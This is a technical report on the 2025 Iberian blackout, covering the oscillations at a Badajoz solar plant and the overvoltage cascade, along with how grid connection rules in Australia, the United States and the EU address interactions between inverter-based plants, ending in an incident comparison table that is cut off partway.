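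The panel's earlier factual report, quoted in Reversemode's *What happened at Iberdrola's 'Núñez de Balboa' PV Power Plant?* (2025), includes a recording from an unnamed plant in Badajoz. The plant's active power swung by about 200 MW and its reactive power by about 180 megavars (Mvar). Spanish solar plants were supposed to keep the two in a fixed ratio. At the ratio Reversemode reads off the recording, a 200 MW swing would change reactive power by only about 40 Mvar, so something else in the plant's controls, or in their response to the grid, was also changing reactive power.

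Official reports did not name the plant, but Spanish media and Reversemode identified it as Núñez de Balboa, owned by the utility Iberdrola. Beatriz Corredor, the president of Red Eléctrica, told the Spanish Senate that Red Eléctrica had physical evidence of poor control at a large solar plant in Badajoz. She added that the plant had failed in a similar way the year before and that its managers had spoken of an experiment in how they ran it. Iberdrola denied any malfunction and said it would take Corredor to court.

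Rouco and colleagues dispute that the oscillation was forced, in a study commissioned by Iberdrola and another utility, Endesa. They regard it as a natural swing between Iberia and the rest of Europe, because the swing in power exchanged across the border was comparable to that in the later 0.2 Hz event. The comparison is loose, since the first swing was 470 MW, less than a third of the later 1,480 MW. They argue more convincingly that, even if the oscillation was forced, it could grow large only if its frequency was close to one of the grid's own modes and that mode had little damping. The border flow swung by more than twice as much as the plant's output, so either the grid amplified the plant's oscillation or other plants contributed to it.

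A cycle at 0.63 Hz lasts 1.6 seconds, which is slow enough for the plant's controller to have caused the oscillation. Reversemode points out that comparing the controller's data with the inverters' would help show which was responsible. It describes all the inverters at the site as coming from the same manufacturer, so a mismatch between manufacturers would not explain an oscillation that started there.

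### Were several devices reacting to one another?

*Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Agora Energiewende, instead attributes the instability to the controls of several electronic devices, which reacted to one another in ways that made it worse. Kritzinger links this to the panel's term "converter-driven instability", which can occur without any device malfunctioning, and adds that the panel had not fully established what interacted with what.

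The panel's finding supports only part of that. "Converter-driven" describes the kind of equipment involved, not the number of devices, so one plant reacting with the grid would qualify. "Forced" suggests a single source. The two labels are compatible because an unstable control loop inside one plant, swinging between its limits, looks from outside the plant like a steady driving force.

Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, offers some support for a wider interaction. Working from the final report's summary, he said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* that the converter instability had interacted with other generating equipment in the area. That could mean that other controllers sustained the oscillation, or only that they responded to it. By contrast, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* attributes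 the oscillation to a faulty inverter control. The evidence favours one main source, probably with some contribution from the grid, and does not establish a loop among several devices. Kritzinger's description fits the overvoltage cascade rather better than the oscillations.

### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

French and Spanish operators had an agreed protocol for oscillations. Oscillations between regions die away faster when the electrical path between them is stronger and carries less power. Spanish operators therefore connected 11 transmission lines. They reduced scheduled exports to France from 2,300 MW to 1,500 MW and then to 1,000 MW, and later cut exports to Portugal by 545 MW. They also set the direct-current link with France to send a constant 1,000 MW.

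Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that estimated damping rose from near zero to about 6 percent for the 0.63 Hz oscillation and about 4 percent for the 0.2 Hz mode. The improvement at 0.2 Hz is good evidence that the protocol worked. The 0.63 Hz figure is weaker evidence, because an oscillation sustained by a steady push also looks undamped, and the estimate would recover when the push stopped. Red Eléctrica says the 0.63 Hz oscillation ended once the plant stabilised. If so, disconnecting the plant might have stopped it without changing the rest of the grid, but Red Eléctrica identified the oscillation as forced only in its later analysis.

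These remedies raise the voltage because of how a long line handles reactive power. Its capacitance supplies reactive power all the time, while its inductance consumes an amount that grows with the square of the current:

Q = X × I²

A line's inductance consumes reactive power equal to I²X in each of the three phases, where X is the line's reactance and I the current. Suppose a line's capacitance supplies 60 Mvar and its inductance consumes 120 Mvar when the line carries 800 MW. The line absorbs a net 60 Mvar, which holds the voltage down. If exports fall and the line carries only 400 MW, its inductance consumes 30 Mvar, so the line supplies a net 30 Mvar. If operators instead leave the flow at 800 MW but switch in an identical line in parallel, each line carries half the power. The pair then consumes 60 Mvar and supplies 120 Mvar, for a net supply of 60 Mvar. Either measure raises the voltage,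 and Spain's operators used both.

Operators may also have gained less damping from connecting extra lines than from cutting the power flow. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tested a standard four-generator model. Increasing the number of lines between its two halves from two to four raised the damping from 2.4 to 6.2 percent when the flow between them was heavy, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 percent when it was light. The Spanish grid is far more complicated, but the result suggests that extra lines add less damping once operators have cut the flow. The capacitance of those lines still supplies reactive power.

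The oscillations had pulled the average voltage down, so operators also disconnected shunt reactors, which are coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. This left the grid less able to limit a later rise in voltage. When the voltage began to rise at 12:22, operators started reconnecting the reactors by hand, and by 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Red Eléctrica had also asked for a gas power station in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start.

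None of these decisions was reckless, because the voltage was still within its legal limits at 12:30 and operators had good reason to fear a growing oscillation. It is hard to say how much of the later voltage rise came from their actions, because an ordinary change in cross-border trading was also under way and many small solar installations were disconnecting or cutting their output.

### The cascade

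From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points on the grid. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW over the next 48 seconds. Under Spanish rules these plants ran at a fixed power factor, which meant that their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power whatever the voltage was doing. Alalem Albustami and Taha, in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate the effect for plants that absorb reactive power at a power factor of 0.98:

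ΔQ = 500 × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 100 Mvar

The grid therefore lost about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption just as it needed more. This estimate assumes a power factor of 0.98, but the actual figure probably varied between plants.

Smaller wind and solar units cut their output by another 208 MW, and demand on local networks seemed to rise by about 317 MW. The panel attributed part of that rise to rooftop solar tripping on high voltage. Homes that had been supplying themselves then drew power from the grid. This left less power flowing along the long lines to the north, and the large plants disconnected next.

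| Time | Event | Generation lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
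| 12:33:24 | Direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses | |

Red Eléctrica counted a smaller loss for the third group, 834 MW, but estimated from the fall in frequency that the true loss was about 1,150 MW. The exact order of events is also uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that not all the recordings share an accurate clock.

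The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar, more than the estimated loss from the 500 MW reduction. When they disconnected, the voltage at their transmission substation rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, so the voltage there was within limits before and after the trip.

The protection tripped anyway because its relay measured the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of the transformer connecting the plants to the grid. Operators can change a transformer's ratio by moving its tap, but this takes time. Red Eléctrica inferred that the tap was still set for the low voltages during the oscillations. A tap position that gives 230 kilovolts when the grid is at 380, for example, gives 253 when the grid reaches 418. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) finds the same problem in the North American standard, which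 uses the voltage on the grid side of the transformer to define when a plant must stay connected.

Nineteen seconds after the Granada trip, 1,655 MW disconnected in less than two seconds. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds before the collapse, and that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise. Spain had one STATCOM, a device that adjusts reactive power almost instantly, with a capacity of 150 Mvar. Even if it had been beside Granada with its full capacity available, it could not have replaced the reactive power absorption lost in that one trip.

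Conventional power stations were required to control voltage and should have done most of that work, but several reached their reactive power target less than 75 percent of the time. According to Red Eléctrica, simulations by panel members from outside the company showed that the blackout would not have happened if those units had absorbed more reactive power. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

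The emergency defences worked as designed and made the overvoltage worse. As the frequency fell, relays disconnected pumps and then customers. This left the lines lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage. The direct-current link, in the constant-power setting chosen to stop the oscillations, kept exporting 1,000 MW while the system was running out of generation.

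### Harm without an oscillation

An overvoltage relay protects its own plant by disconnecting it. The disconnection raises the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose relays then disconnect them too. Unlike an oscillation, the cascade needed no delayed correction or reversal.

Whether a cascade runs away depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage compared with the gap between the plants' relay settings, and no individual owner controls that comparison. Suppose a row of plants has relays set to trip at 421, 422, 423 kilovolts and so on, and the voltage drifts up to 421. If each trip raises the voltage by 0.6 kilovolts, the first plant disconnects, the voltage reaches 421.6 and the cascade stops. If each trip raises it by 1.2 kilovolts, the second plant disconnects at 422.2, the third at 423.4, and every other plant follows. The excess over the 1-kilovolt gap also builds up, so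 after the fifth trip two plants disconnect together.

The impedance test would miss this problem because it relies on small ripples, and a relay does nothing until the voltage crosses its threshold. Studying one plant at a time would also miss it, because each relay would protect its plant from the voltage applied in the study.

One objection is that the cascade was a series of individual errors. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, and the panel found that many protection settings diverged from the rules or from what the system needed. Some relays tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. If every plant had stayed connected as required, the cascade would probably have been smaller, or might not have started.

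Errors explain only part of what happened. Renewable plants that kept a fixed power factor were obeying the rules when they stopped absorbing reactive power. The rules also left almost no safety margin, because the grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. An owner who set a relay slightly low to allow for measurement error would have been protecting expensive equipment, but would also have made the next disconnection more likely. The harm came from settings that different people had chosen for separate reasons and that all affected the same voltage. Neither the panel, in its briefing, nor Red Eléctrica blames incompatible products from different manufacturers.

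### The argument over responsibility

According to the Energy Institute, the Spanish government's June 2025 report blamed both Red Eléctrica and the owners of conventional power stations, who then blamed each other. The owners have evidence that Red Eléctrica relied on hand-switched reactors and had too little voltage control available at short notice. Red Eléctrica has evidence that some power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and that some plants disconnected while the transmission voltage was within limits.

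The panel's final report does not clear Red Eléctrica of blame, although the company read it as a complete vindication. Red Eléctrica's press release of 20 March 2026 says that nothing attributable to the company could have caused the blackout, and notes that the panel did not list the day's generation schedule among the causes. But the panel did include the manual operation of shunt reactors in its analysis of causes, and the ENTSO-E briefing explains that the report does not assign liability to anyone, leaving that to the national authorities. In April, Red Eléctrica (2026) again denied any fault and drew attention to one plant that people in the industry had suspected from the first hours.

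Missing records will make the dispute harder to resolve. Owners of some plants that tripped before the blackout told the panel they had no fault recordings. These owners are best placed to explain the trips, but they may also have to pay for them. Without the recordings, the panel could not establish why those plants had disconnected.

ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, whatever the type of generation, and rejected some commentators' claim that solar and wind power as such were to blame. His view is fair as far as the technology goes, because inverters can control voltage quickly. Strategic Energy (2025) reports that renewable plants were technically ready to do this, but Spanish rules at the time did not allow it. In practice, then, the way Spain had connected and regulated its renewables did matter. A shrinking number of conventional stations had to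 hold the voltage steady, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power was.

### What the panel recommended, and what Spain changed

The panel recommended a common framework for monitoring and improving the damping of oscillations across continental Europe, in which operators would share models and tune their stabilisers. It also recommended more high-resolution recorders that could locate the source of an oscillation in real time. These recorders might have helped a lot on 28 April, because operators who knew that one plant was driving the 0.63 Hz oscillation could have dealt with that plant first.

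The panel asked grid operators to check that plants' protection relay settings match the needs of the system, and recommended that small solar installations be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. It also proposed routinely investigating unexpected trips, even harmless ones. Shortly after 11:00 that day, two railway transformers in Zaragoza had disconnected during a rise in voltage, although the transmission grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to the blackout.

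Other recommendations would weaken the cascade at several points. Renewable plants would respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and would change their output more gradually. Shunt reactors would switch automatically. Spain would keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin of at least 15 kilovolts before plants may disconnect. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

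Alalem Albustami and Taha propose that operators predict such a cascade by calculating the voltage at each relay after a possible trip. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid, their method flagged every event that led to a further trip. In practice, it would need accurate relay settings, and the Spanish investigation showed that operators do not always have them.

Spain's reform has centred on who must control voltage. A 2014 decree tied renewable plants' reactive power to their output, while a separate procedure, P.O. 7.4, required conventional stations to respond to the voltage. The main recommendation in Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) was a voltage control service covering every type of generation. By October 2025, Spain had repealed a package known as the "anti-blackout" rules, which the solar industry association UNEF regretted. In March 2026, Red Eléctrica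 said that many of the panel's recommendations were in place or under way, and Kritzinger wrote a month later that Spain had begun to close the gap in its requirements for inverters. Neither said how many plants had switched to voltage control.

Maio reports that Spain also commissioned a second 150 Mvar STATCOM after the blackout, at Tabernas in the south-east, and planned two more. Together, the four could supply or absorb 600 Mvar within a fraction of a second. But reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so a device in Galicia would do little to control voltage in Granada.

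Voltage control by many solar plants carries the same danger as the earlier worked example of three identical plants. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a case in the eastern United States on 6 April 2026, when a line outage weakened the grid around several solar plants and reactive power began to swing at 0.22 Hz over a wide area. The swings died away when operators switched the line back in. Initial analysis suggests that the plants' controllers became unstable on the weakened grid. Spain therefore has to tune its new voltage controls together and test them with lines out of service, or it could replace the risk of another overvoltage cascade with more oscillations.

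## How connection rules changed

Tuning Spain's solar plants together requires someone with a duty to study them as a group and the authority to make owners change settings. Older connection rules mostly provided neither. Owners had to show that a plant could control its voltage and stay connected through a fault, and engineers assessed each plant at its own connection point. Australia has moved furthest from that approach. The United States started with recordings and computer models and then turned to studies of whole areas, while the European Union is still revising its rules for generators.

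### Australia's duty to do no harm

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the rules for the grid in the country's east and south. In September 2017 it gave new generators a duty to "do no harm". The duty took effect on 17 November and does not cover rooftop solar. Under AEMC's *Managing power system fault levels* (2017), the network company assesses how each new generator would affect the stability of the grid and of nearby generators. A new generator that would make either unstable pays for the remedy.

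The same rule made transmission companies responsible for keeping the grid strong enough in general. AEMO sets a minimum fault level at chosen points, and the local transmission company has to make up any shortfall that AEMO declares. AEMO declared a shortfall at Red Cliffs in 2019.

An earlier draft would have guaranteed each generator a minimum short-circuit ratio. AEMC dropped the guarantee because the ratio was too simple a measure of risk and because both generators and network companies would have had reasons to set it wastefully high.

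But the duty had a large gap, because it applied only while a generator was negotiating its connection, and only on the information available then. It also made projects queue, since each one changed the grid that the next had to be tested against. The consultancy DIgSILENT Pacific complained in its slides that this delayed connections and led to expensive fixes. Developers also lacked access to the wide-area model, and as the firm put it, "Can't propose settings to fix what you can't model." The firm advises developers, so it had an interest in the argument, but SMA's engineers had run into the same obstacle.

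### Paying for grid strength in advance

AEMC's second reform, *Efficient management of system strength on the power system* (2021), took effect in stages, mainly on 1 December 2022 and 15 March 2023. Transmission companies now plan for the plants they expect and buy or build grid strength before those plants arrive. In New South Wales, Transgrid must have enough grid strength available at all times, according to its *System strength for network connections*.

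A developer can either offset its own effect on the grid, for example with a synchronous condenser or a grid-forming battery, or pay a charge to the transmission company. The charge depends on a unit price, the plant's location and how much grid strength the plant uses up. AEMO's *System Strength Impact Assessment Guidelines* (2024) estimates the reduction in available fault level as

reduction = (lowest ratio at which the plant is stable − 1.2) × rated power

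AEMO subtracts 1.2 because the wider grid would have voltage problems below roughly that ratio, regardless of how the plant behaved. The guidelines include worked examples for three hypothetical plants.

| Plant | Rated power | Lowest stable ratio | Reduction in fault level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older inverter-based plant | 100 MW | 4.2 | 300 MVA |
| Grid-following wind farm | 25 MW | 3.0 | 45 MVA |
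| Wind farm with a grid-forming battery | 50 MW | 1.62 | 21 MVA |

The plant with the battery uses less than a quarter as much grid strength per megawatt as the ordinary wind farm. This difference gives developers a reason to buy better controls. Under the 2017 rule, developers had that reason only if their plants would otherwise have failed their assessment.

The formula still uses a ratio measured at 50 Hz, so a plant could pay a small charge and still have a badly damped mode at 17 Hz. AEMO therefore requires a detailed stability study even from developers who pay the charge.

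### Stability before speed

AEMC's *Improving the NEM access standards* (2025) rewrote the technical requirements, effective 21 August 2025. Plants must now prioritise stability over speed in their voltage control across a range of grid impedances, and the network company must specify the typical and highest impedances. The rule also removes obstacles to controlling voltage inside individual inverters, where Fan had argued that fast control belongs.

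Plants must now also detect unstable operation and respond to it. AEMC's draft would have made the response automatic, but the final rule does not. That change looks wise. AEMO acknowledged in its *S5.2.5.10 Initial Summary Guide* (2022) that the technology for identifying an oscillation's source was not fully mature, so a plant that was damping the oscillation might trip itself by mistake. Many plants tripping together could also start a cascade like Spain's.

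The standard for the grid as a whole is broader. AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Improving the NEM access standards)* (2025) provides that in steady conditions plants should not "create, amplify or reflect instabilities". "Amplify" matters because it covers a plant like farm 1 in West Murray, which could make a neighbour's oscillation worse without starting one. But the 2025 changes do not alter existing connection agreements, so older plants keep the standards they agreed to.

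### The United States: recordings, then models, then studies

In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 901, which directed NERC to write new standards for inverter-based plants. Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* describes four milestones. The first is a work plan, and the other three each produce a group of standards, which become mandatory once FERC approves them.

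| Subject | Filing with FERC | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording, ride-through and performance | November 2024 | All approved by July 2025 |
| Models and data | November 2025 | Approved 19 February 2026 |
| Operations and planning studies | Due by 4 November 2026 | Still being drafted in February 2026 |

The first group has three standards. PRC-028 requires plants to record disturbances. PRC-029 requires them to stay connected and keep supplying current while voltage and frequency remain within set limits. PRC-030 requires owners to investigate unexpected changes in a plant's output and correct the cause.

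Better recordings would have helped in nearly every case described so far. The ride-through standard is meant to prevent failures like Hornsea's. It exempts plants whose hardware cannot comply, and FERC ordered NERC to clarify what evidence an owner needs to claim the exemption. Requiring plants to stay connected also makes it more important that their controls are stable.

The second group contains five standards on sharing data and checking models, according to FERC (2026). One of the projects behind them is on EMT modelling, according to the American Public Power Association. Progress will be slow, since NERC's target for full implementation is 1 January 2030. The planning standards come last and are closest to the problem of neighbouring controllers. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* covers changes to the main standard on how utilities plan their transmission networks.

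This sequence makes sense, because a study of twenty plants is of little use if their models are wrong. As a result, for three years after Order 901, its new standards did more to improve evidence about each plant than to require tests of plants together. The rules are at least covering more owners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025) describes a proposal to apply another set of existing standards to certain inverter-based plants by 15 May 2026.

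In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2800, a standard with more detailed requirements for inverter-based plants on transmission networks. It is voluntary until a utility or regulator adopts it. It specifies a damping ratio of at least 0.3 in a plant's voltage control, so each swing is at most about 14 percent as large as the one before.

In the worked example of identical plants, one plant alone has a damping ratio of about 0.5 and easily meets the damping threshold. Two together have a ratio of about 0.14, so they are stable but would fail, and three are unstable. The threshold is good, but it protects the grid only if the test includes the neighbouring plants.

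### Europe's unfinished revision

The EU's code for connecting generators dates from April 2016, and it left out batteries. ACER, the agency of EU energy regulators, proposed a revision in December 2023, partly to catch up with changes in technology (ACER, 2023). The European Commission then put the work aside because of a heavy workload and a lack of staff, according to 2025 minutes of the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee.

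The Commission published its draft on 8 July 2026 and took comments until 25 August. *Reinstate established deadlines for the national implementation of the NC RfG 2.0*, a response from the German technical body VDE FNN, says the text comes largely from ACER. In *Wind & Solar Track*, Giner Folqués of ENTSO-E expected the new code to enter into force at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The code doesn't need a vote by member states, which should help it meet that schedule.

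The code addresses weak grids mainly by requiring grid-forming capability. pv magazine (2025) reports that this would apply to new storage and renewable plants above 1 MW, and to existing ones only after substantial modification. The requirements are "non-exhaustive", meaning the code sets the general duty and each country fills in the details. ENTSO-E (2025) published a technical report to guide those choices.

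A grid-forming plant can steady neighbouring plants, as one did on Kauai. But the requirement still describes what each plant must be able to do, and grid-forming inverters can become unstable on strong grids or when several operate together. National operators will have to check for such instability themselves. The EU's code for direct-current links already provides for interaction studies, in Article 29.

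Older plants are the main point of dispute. In its *Review of the Network Code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), BDEW, the German energy industry's association, wants tighter limits on applying the new code to these plants and an exemption for any that connected before the 2016 code. Owners have a fair complaint, because they priced their projects on the old rules. But if BDEW's proposals are adopted, nobody will be able to require changes to the plants with the least-studied controls.

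### What a connection study now involves

Australia's guidelines describe the process in the most detail. The process starts with an EMT model of the actual site, including the transformers, the plant controller and the settings the plant will use. A manufacturer's general model of the inverter is not enough.

Engineers first connect this model to a simple simulated grid with a short-circuit ratio of 3 or lower. The model must run steadily for more than 30 seconds, then recover from faults and voltage steps without oscillating. Engineers test batteries at full charge, full discharge and zero power, because an inverter exporting no power can still take part in an oscillation, as happened in West Murray.

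The model also has to match the plant's actual behaviour. AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) covers accuracy limits, validation and what happens when a model does not meet the requirements. Before construction, engineers can compare the model only with tests on individual inverters or control hardware. They can check the behaviour of the whole plant only once it is running, so the study used to decide whether to build it relies on a model that nobody has fully validated.

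The network company then runs a wide-area simulation, adding nearby plants that could affect the new plant or be affected by it, including those with signed connection agreements that are not yet built. It varies demand, power flows and the number of spinning generators, and simulates the loss of lines. It also has to look for controllers that destabilise one another without a fault to trigger them, which is how the 17 Hz oscillation often began.

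No one can simulate every combination, so engineers use scans and quick calculations to find the dangerous ones. AESO's *Sub Synchronous Oscillations Guideline*, from the grid operator in Alberta, includes impedance methods of the kind AEMO used. It also lists the unit interaction factor, an old check on whether a converter might excite the shaft of a nearby generator:

UIF = (converter rating / generator rating) × (1 − SC₀/SC₁)²

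SC₁ is the fault level at the converter with the generator running, and SC₀ is the level without it. Engineers usually investigate further if the factor exceeds 0.1. For a 400 MVA converter near a 500 MVA generator, the factor is 0.05 if the fault level is 6,000 MVA with the generator and 4,500 MVA without it. If line outages reduce those levels to 3,000 and 1,500 MVA, the factor rises to 0.2. A screening study that leaves out the outages would miss the risk.

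If the study finds an oscillation, engineers retune the controls and run the study again. The plant then connects in stages, with tests at each level of output. Hornsea shows why these staged tests matter, because its voltage tests took place before the turbines were connected. High-speed recorders stay in place afterwards to capture any oscillations the study missed.

### Who pays, and who has to retune

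In Australia the developer of the new plant normally does both. If a wide-area study shows that the plant would be unstable, the network company has to find the root cause. AEMO's guidelines then list the options: improve the grid-strength services that the transmission company provides, retune the new plant or add equipment to it, or have the developer change the plant's size, location or technology. The list does not include retuning a neighbouring plant, even where that would be the cheapest fix.

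The approach is practical because the newcomer's engineers are still at work, its settings are not final, and it has a strong reason to cooperate. But it can make the newcomer pay for another plant's poor controls. If farm 3 in West Murray had connected first and a neighbour that connected later had made it unstable, a rule aimed at newcomers would have made the neighbour pay for farm 3's poor controls.

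Existing plants do have some duties. Those subject to Australia's newer short-circuit-ratio standards must keep meeting them even if the grid around them changes. A company that suspects a plant of breaking the rules can also ask for it to be tested or simulated. The company pays unless the plant is found to be breaking the rules, in which case the plant's owner pays.

The American standard PRC-030 instead makes the owner of whichever plant performed unexpectedly responsible, whether the plant is old or new. This is fairer when one plant has a clear defect, but it helps less when two plants each meet their own requirements and oscillate only when they interact, because neither owner has an obvious defect to correct.

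### Delay, secrecy and software updates

The most common objection to these studies is that they take too long. Each network scan can take days, and Australia sets no fixed deadline for the results of a full assessment. The guidelines allow a network company to study several nearby projects as a batch, so it doesn't have to retest each one against the last. But developers who plan their own remedies must first agree to share the cost, which may be hard for rivals with different financing and construction dates.

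A few more weeks of simulation beforehand would have been a short delay compared with the months of restrictions in West Murray. But the same requirement would also have delayed connections in all the regions where the trouble never appeared.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. In a 2018 consultation, AEMO told manufacturers that only AEMO was entitled to their source code and that other companies would receive black-box models (*PSMG Draft Determination and Report*). Network companies can run the studies with these models, but they may have to explain a failed study to a developer without revealing details of the neighbour's equipment.

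A study can also go out of date, because a software update that takes minutes to install can change an inverter's behaviour. Under Australian rules, an owner must get approval before commissioning an alteration that AEMO thinks will affect grid strength. If the change is only to firmware and leaves the plant's ratings alone, the network company has to check stability but need not recalculate the fault level. This shortcut is sensible provided somebody realises that the update matters, but a manufacturer might describe the update as a minor bug fix.

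Stricter approval can also hinder useful changes. DIgSILENT Pacific complained that rule changes had made it harder to improve a plant's control settings, and a long review would have delayed the software update that Hornsea needed. One option would be to approve urgent repairs provisionally, with reduced output and close monitoring, much as AEMO did when SMA changed its software. Even then, a plant's study can become outdated without any action by its owner, because neighbouring plants can also update their software.

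### A rule each device could meet alone

All three objections would weaken if a manufacturer could test one device in private and guarantee that it would behave well whatever else was connected to the grid. Such a test exists for small oscillations. It requires the device to be passive, meaning that it adds no energy to an oscillation at any frequency.

If every device on the grid is passive, nothing can feed an oscillation, however many devices there are and however they are connected. For a simple device that is stable by itself, the condition is

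Re Y(jω) ≥ 0 at every frequency ω

where Y is the device's admittance, the inverse of its impedance, and Re Y is the part that absorbs energy. Real inverters respond differently to swings in the voltage's size and in its angle, so Y becomes a two-by-two table. The condition is then that no mixture of the two swings can draw energy out.

Such a test is attractive because a maker would not need its rivals' code, and a software update would require retesting only the updated device. But no ordinary solar farm can pass at low frequencies because of what people want it to do.

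A plant that holds its power constant has a current of I = P/V, so if the voltage rises by 1 percent, the current falls by about 1 percent. Injecting less current when the voltage is high damps the voltage swing. If instead the voltage keeps its size while its angle swings back and forth, the phase-locked loop follows the angle and turns the plant's current with it. The plant then injects extra current exactly in step with the extra voltage, which feeds the swing.

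In units scaled to the plant's rating, a plant at full output has a conductance of +1 for slow swings in the voltage's size and −1 for slow swings in its angle. For a load that draws constant power, the signs are reversed. No choice of settings removes the negative conductance in either case, and slower control loops only confine it to lower frequencies.

At high frequencies, the difficulty comes from delay in the controller. In a basic current controller with a total delay of T, resistance turns negative above a frequency of 1/(4T). For a delay of 0.2 milliseconds that is 1,250 Hz, in the range where the Chinese and French–Spanish direct-current links oscillated. Faster computation and extra damping loops can raise this limit, so the rule is hard but not impossible to meet at these frequencies.

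Engineers have therefore proposed weaker passivity rules. The simplest requires passivity only above a set frequency, such as 100 Hz, where power control and phase-locked loops have little influence. Such a rule could have prevented resonances like those reported for BorWin1, if someone had measured the real converters, but it would not have prevented the 7, 17 and 18 Hz oscillations in Australia and Hawaii.

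Below the floor, a rule could limit how strongly a plant reacts. If the plant's response at low frequencies is about 1 in scaled units, each trip around the feedback loop multiplies a ripple by about the grid's impedance, Xg, which is one divided by the short-circuit ratio. At a ratio of 5, the ripple shrinks to a fifth of its size on each trip and cannot sustain itself. But if five such plants share the connection, the combined ratio is 1 and the ripple is no longer guaranteed to die out. A plant's real response can also peak well above 1 near the phase-locked loop's own frequency, so the manufacturer would have to measure it there.

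This combination involves more than the device itself, because somebody has to guarantee a minimum grid strength after accounting for all the neighbouring devices. Australia's transmission companies now have roughly that responsibility. A third approach gives each converter a fixed share of the allowed margin, as in the proposal discussed after the Kauai events. Both approaches would reject some combinations that work.

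That may be an acceptable tradeoff where it replaces months of study, but the tests would have to cover every operating condition, including cloud cover over a solar farm. They would also cover only small swings, so they would not have stopped the cascade in Spain.

### Data centres

The same questions apply to large electronic loads. Data centres draw power through converters that hold it nearly constant, so their current falls when the voltage rises. AEMC's draft *Improving the NEM access standards* (March 2026) argues that they can no longer be treated as "passive loads". AEMC meant "passive" in the everyday sense, but data centres are also not passive in the engineering sense, because this response to voltage can amplify oscillations.

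Their protection can also cause trouble. pv magazine's *Australia sets new grid rules to speed up renewable connections* (2025) describes an incident in the United States in which 60 data centres, using 1,500 MW between them, disconnected at once, each presumably to protect its own computers. Losing so much demand raises the grid's voltage and frequency, which may cause something else to disconnect.

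The Australian draft would require large loads to ride through disturbances and manage instability. AEMC scheduled the final decision for 29 October 2026, after objections to the draft led it to convene a technical working group in July. The group considered, among other things, whether owners need guidance on detecting and responding to instability, a problem that generators have not fully solved either. AEMC moved a related dispute, over the lowest short-circuit ratio at which these loads must work, to a separate rule change.

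The draft would also raise the threshold for a large inverter-based load from 5 MW to 30 MW, according to ECD Online's *Why are large data centres facing new grid connection standards?* This would spare smaller sites the cost of a study. But ten 25 MW data centres on one substation would draw 250 MW through similar power supplies, and none would reach the threshold.

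## What the incidents have in common and where they differ

Regulators wrote many of these rules after particular incidents, so how well the rules work elsewhere depends on how much the incidents have in common. The table compares fifteen incidents, and its last column rates the evidence about which equipment took part. The evidence is strong if a repair, a repeat of the event or direct records of each step confirmed the explanation, fair if the explanation rests mainly on models or a single event, and weak if public accounts don't establish which equipment took part.

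| Incident | What interacted with what | Different makers? | Trigger | Consequence | Time to find the cause | Fix | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota, 2007 | Wind turbines and series capacitors | Not disclosed | Planned switching | Damaged turbines and conductors | Unpublished | Unpublished | Fair |
| Texas, 2009 | Wind turbines and series capacitors | Not disclosed | Line fault | Damaged turbines and capacitors | By 2010 | Damping software, less series capacitance | Strong |
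| North China, 2012–13 | Wind turbines and series capacitors | Not disclosed | None needed | 58 oscillations in a year | Unpublished | Damping loops, separate damping converter | Strong |
| BorWin1, 2013–14 | Converters and a cable network | Yes | Rising wind output | Months of shutdown | Still open in January 2015 | Unpublished | Fair on the resonance, weak on each maker's share |
| Xinjiang, 2015 | Wind farms and a weak grid, then generator shafts | Not disclosed | Farms exporting power | Thermal units tripped | Unpublished | Unpublished | Fair |
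| Texas, 2017 | Wind turbines and series capacitors | Yes, between two groups of farms | Line sections opened | Farms tripped | About a year | New turbine software | Strong |
| West Murray, 7–8 Hz | Five solar farms, each other and a weak grid | No | Line fault | Half the inverters off for seven months | Several months | New software and settings at all five | Strong |
| Hornsea One, 2019 | One wind farm's controls and its weak network | Not disclosed | Lightning on a distant line | 737 MW lost before a power cut | About a month | New turbine software | Fair |
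| West Murray, 17 Hz | One solar farm, its neighbours and a weak grid | Not disclosed | Low sunlight, sometimes a line trip | Voltage swings, inverters tripped | Over two and a half years | New settings at one farm | Strong |
| Scotland, 2021 | Not established | Not disclosed | Not established | Large voltage swings | Still open | Spinning plants brought back | Weak |
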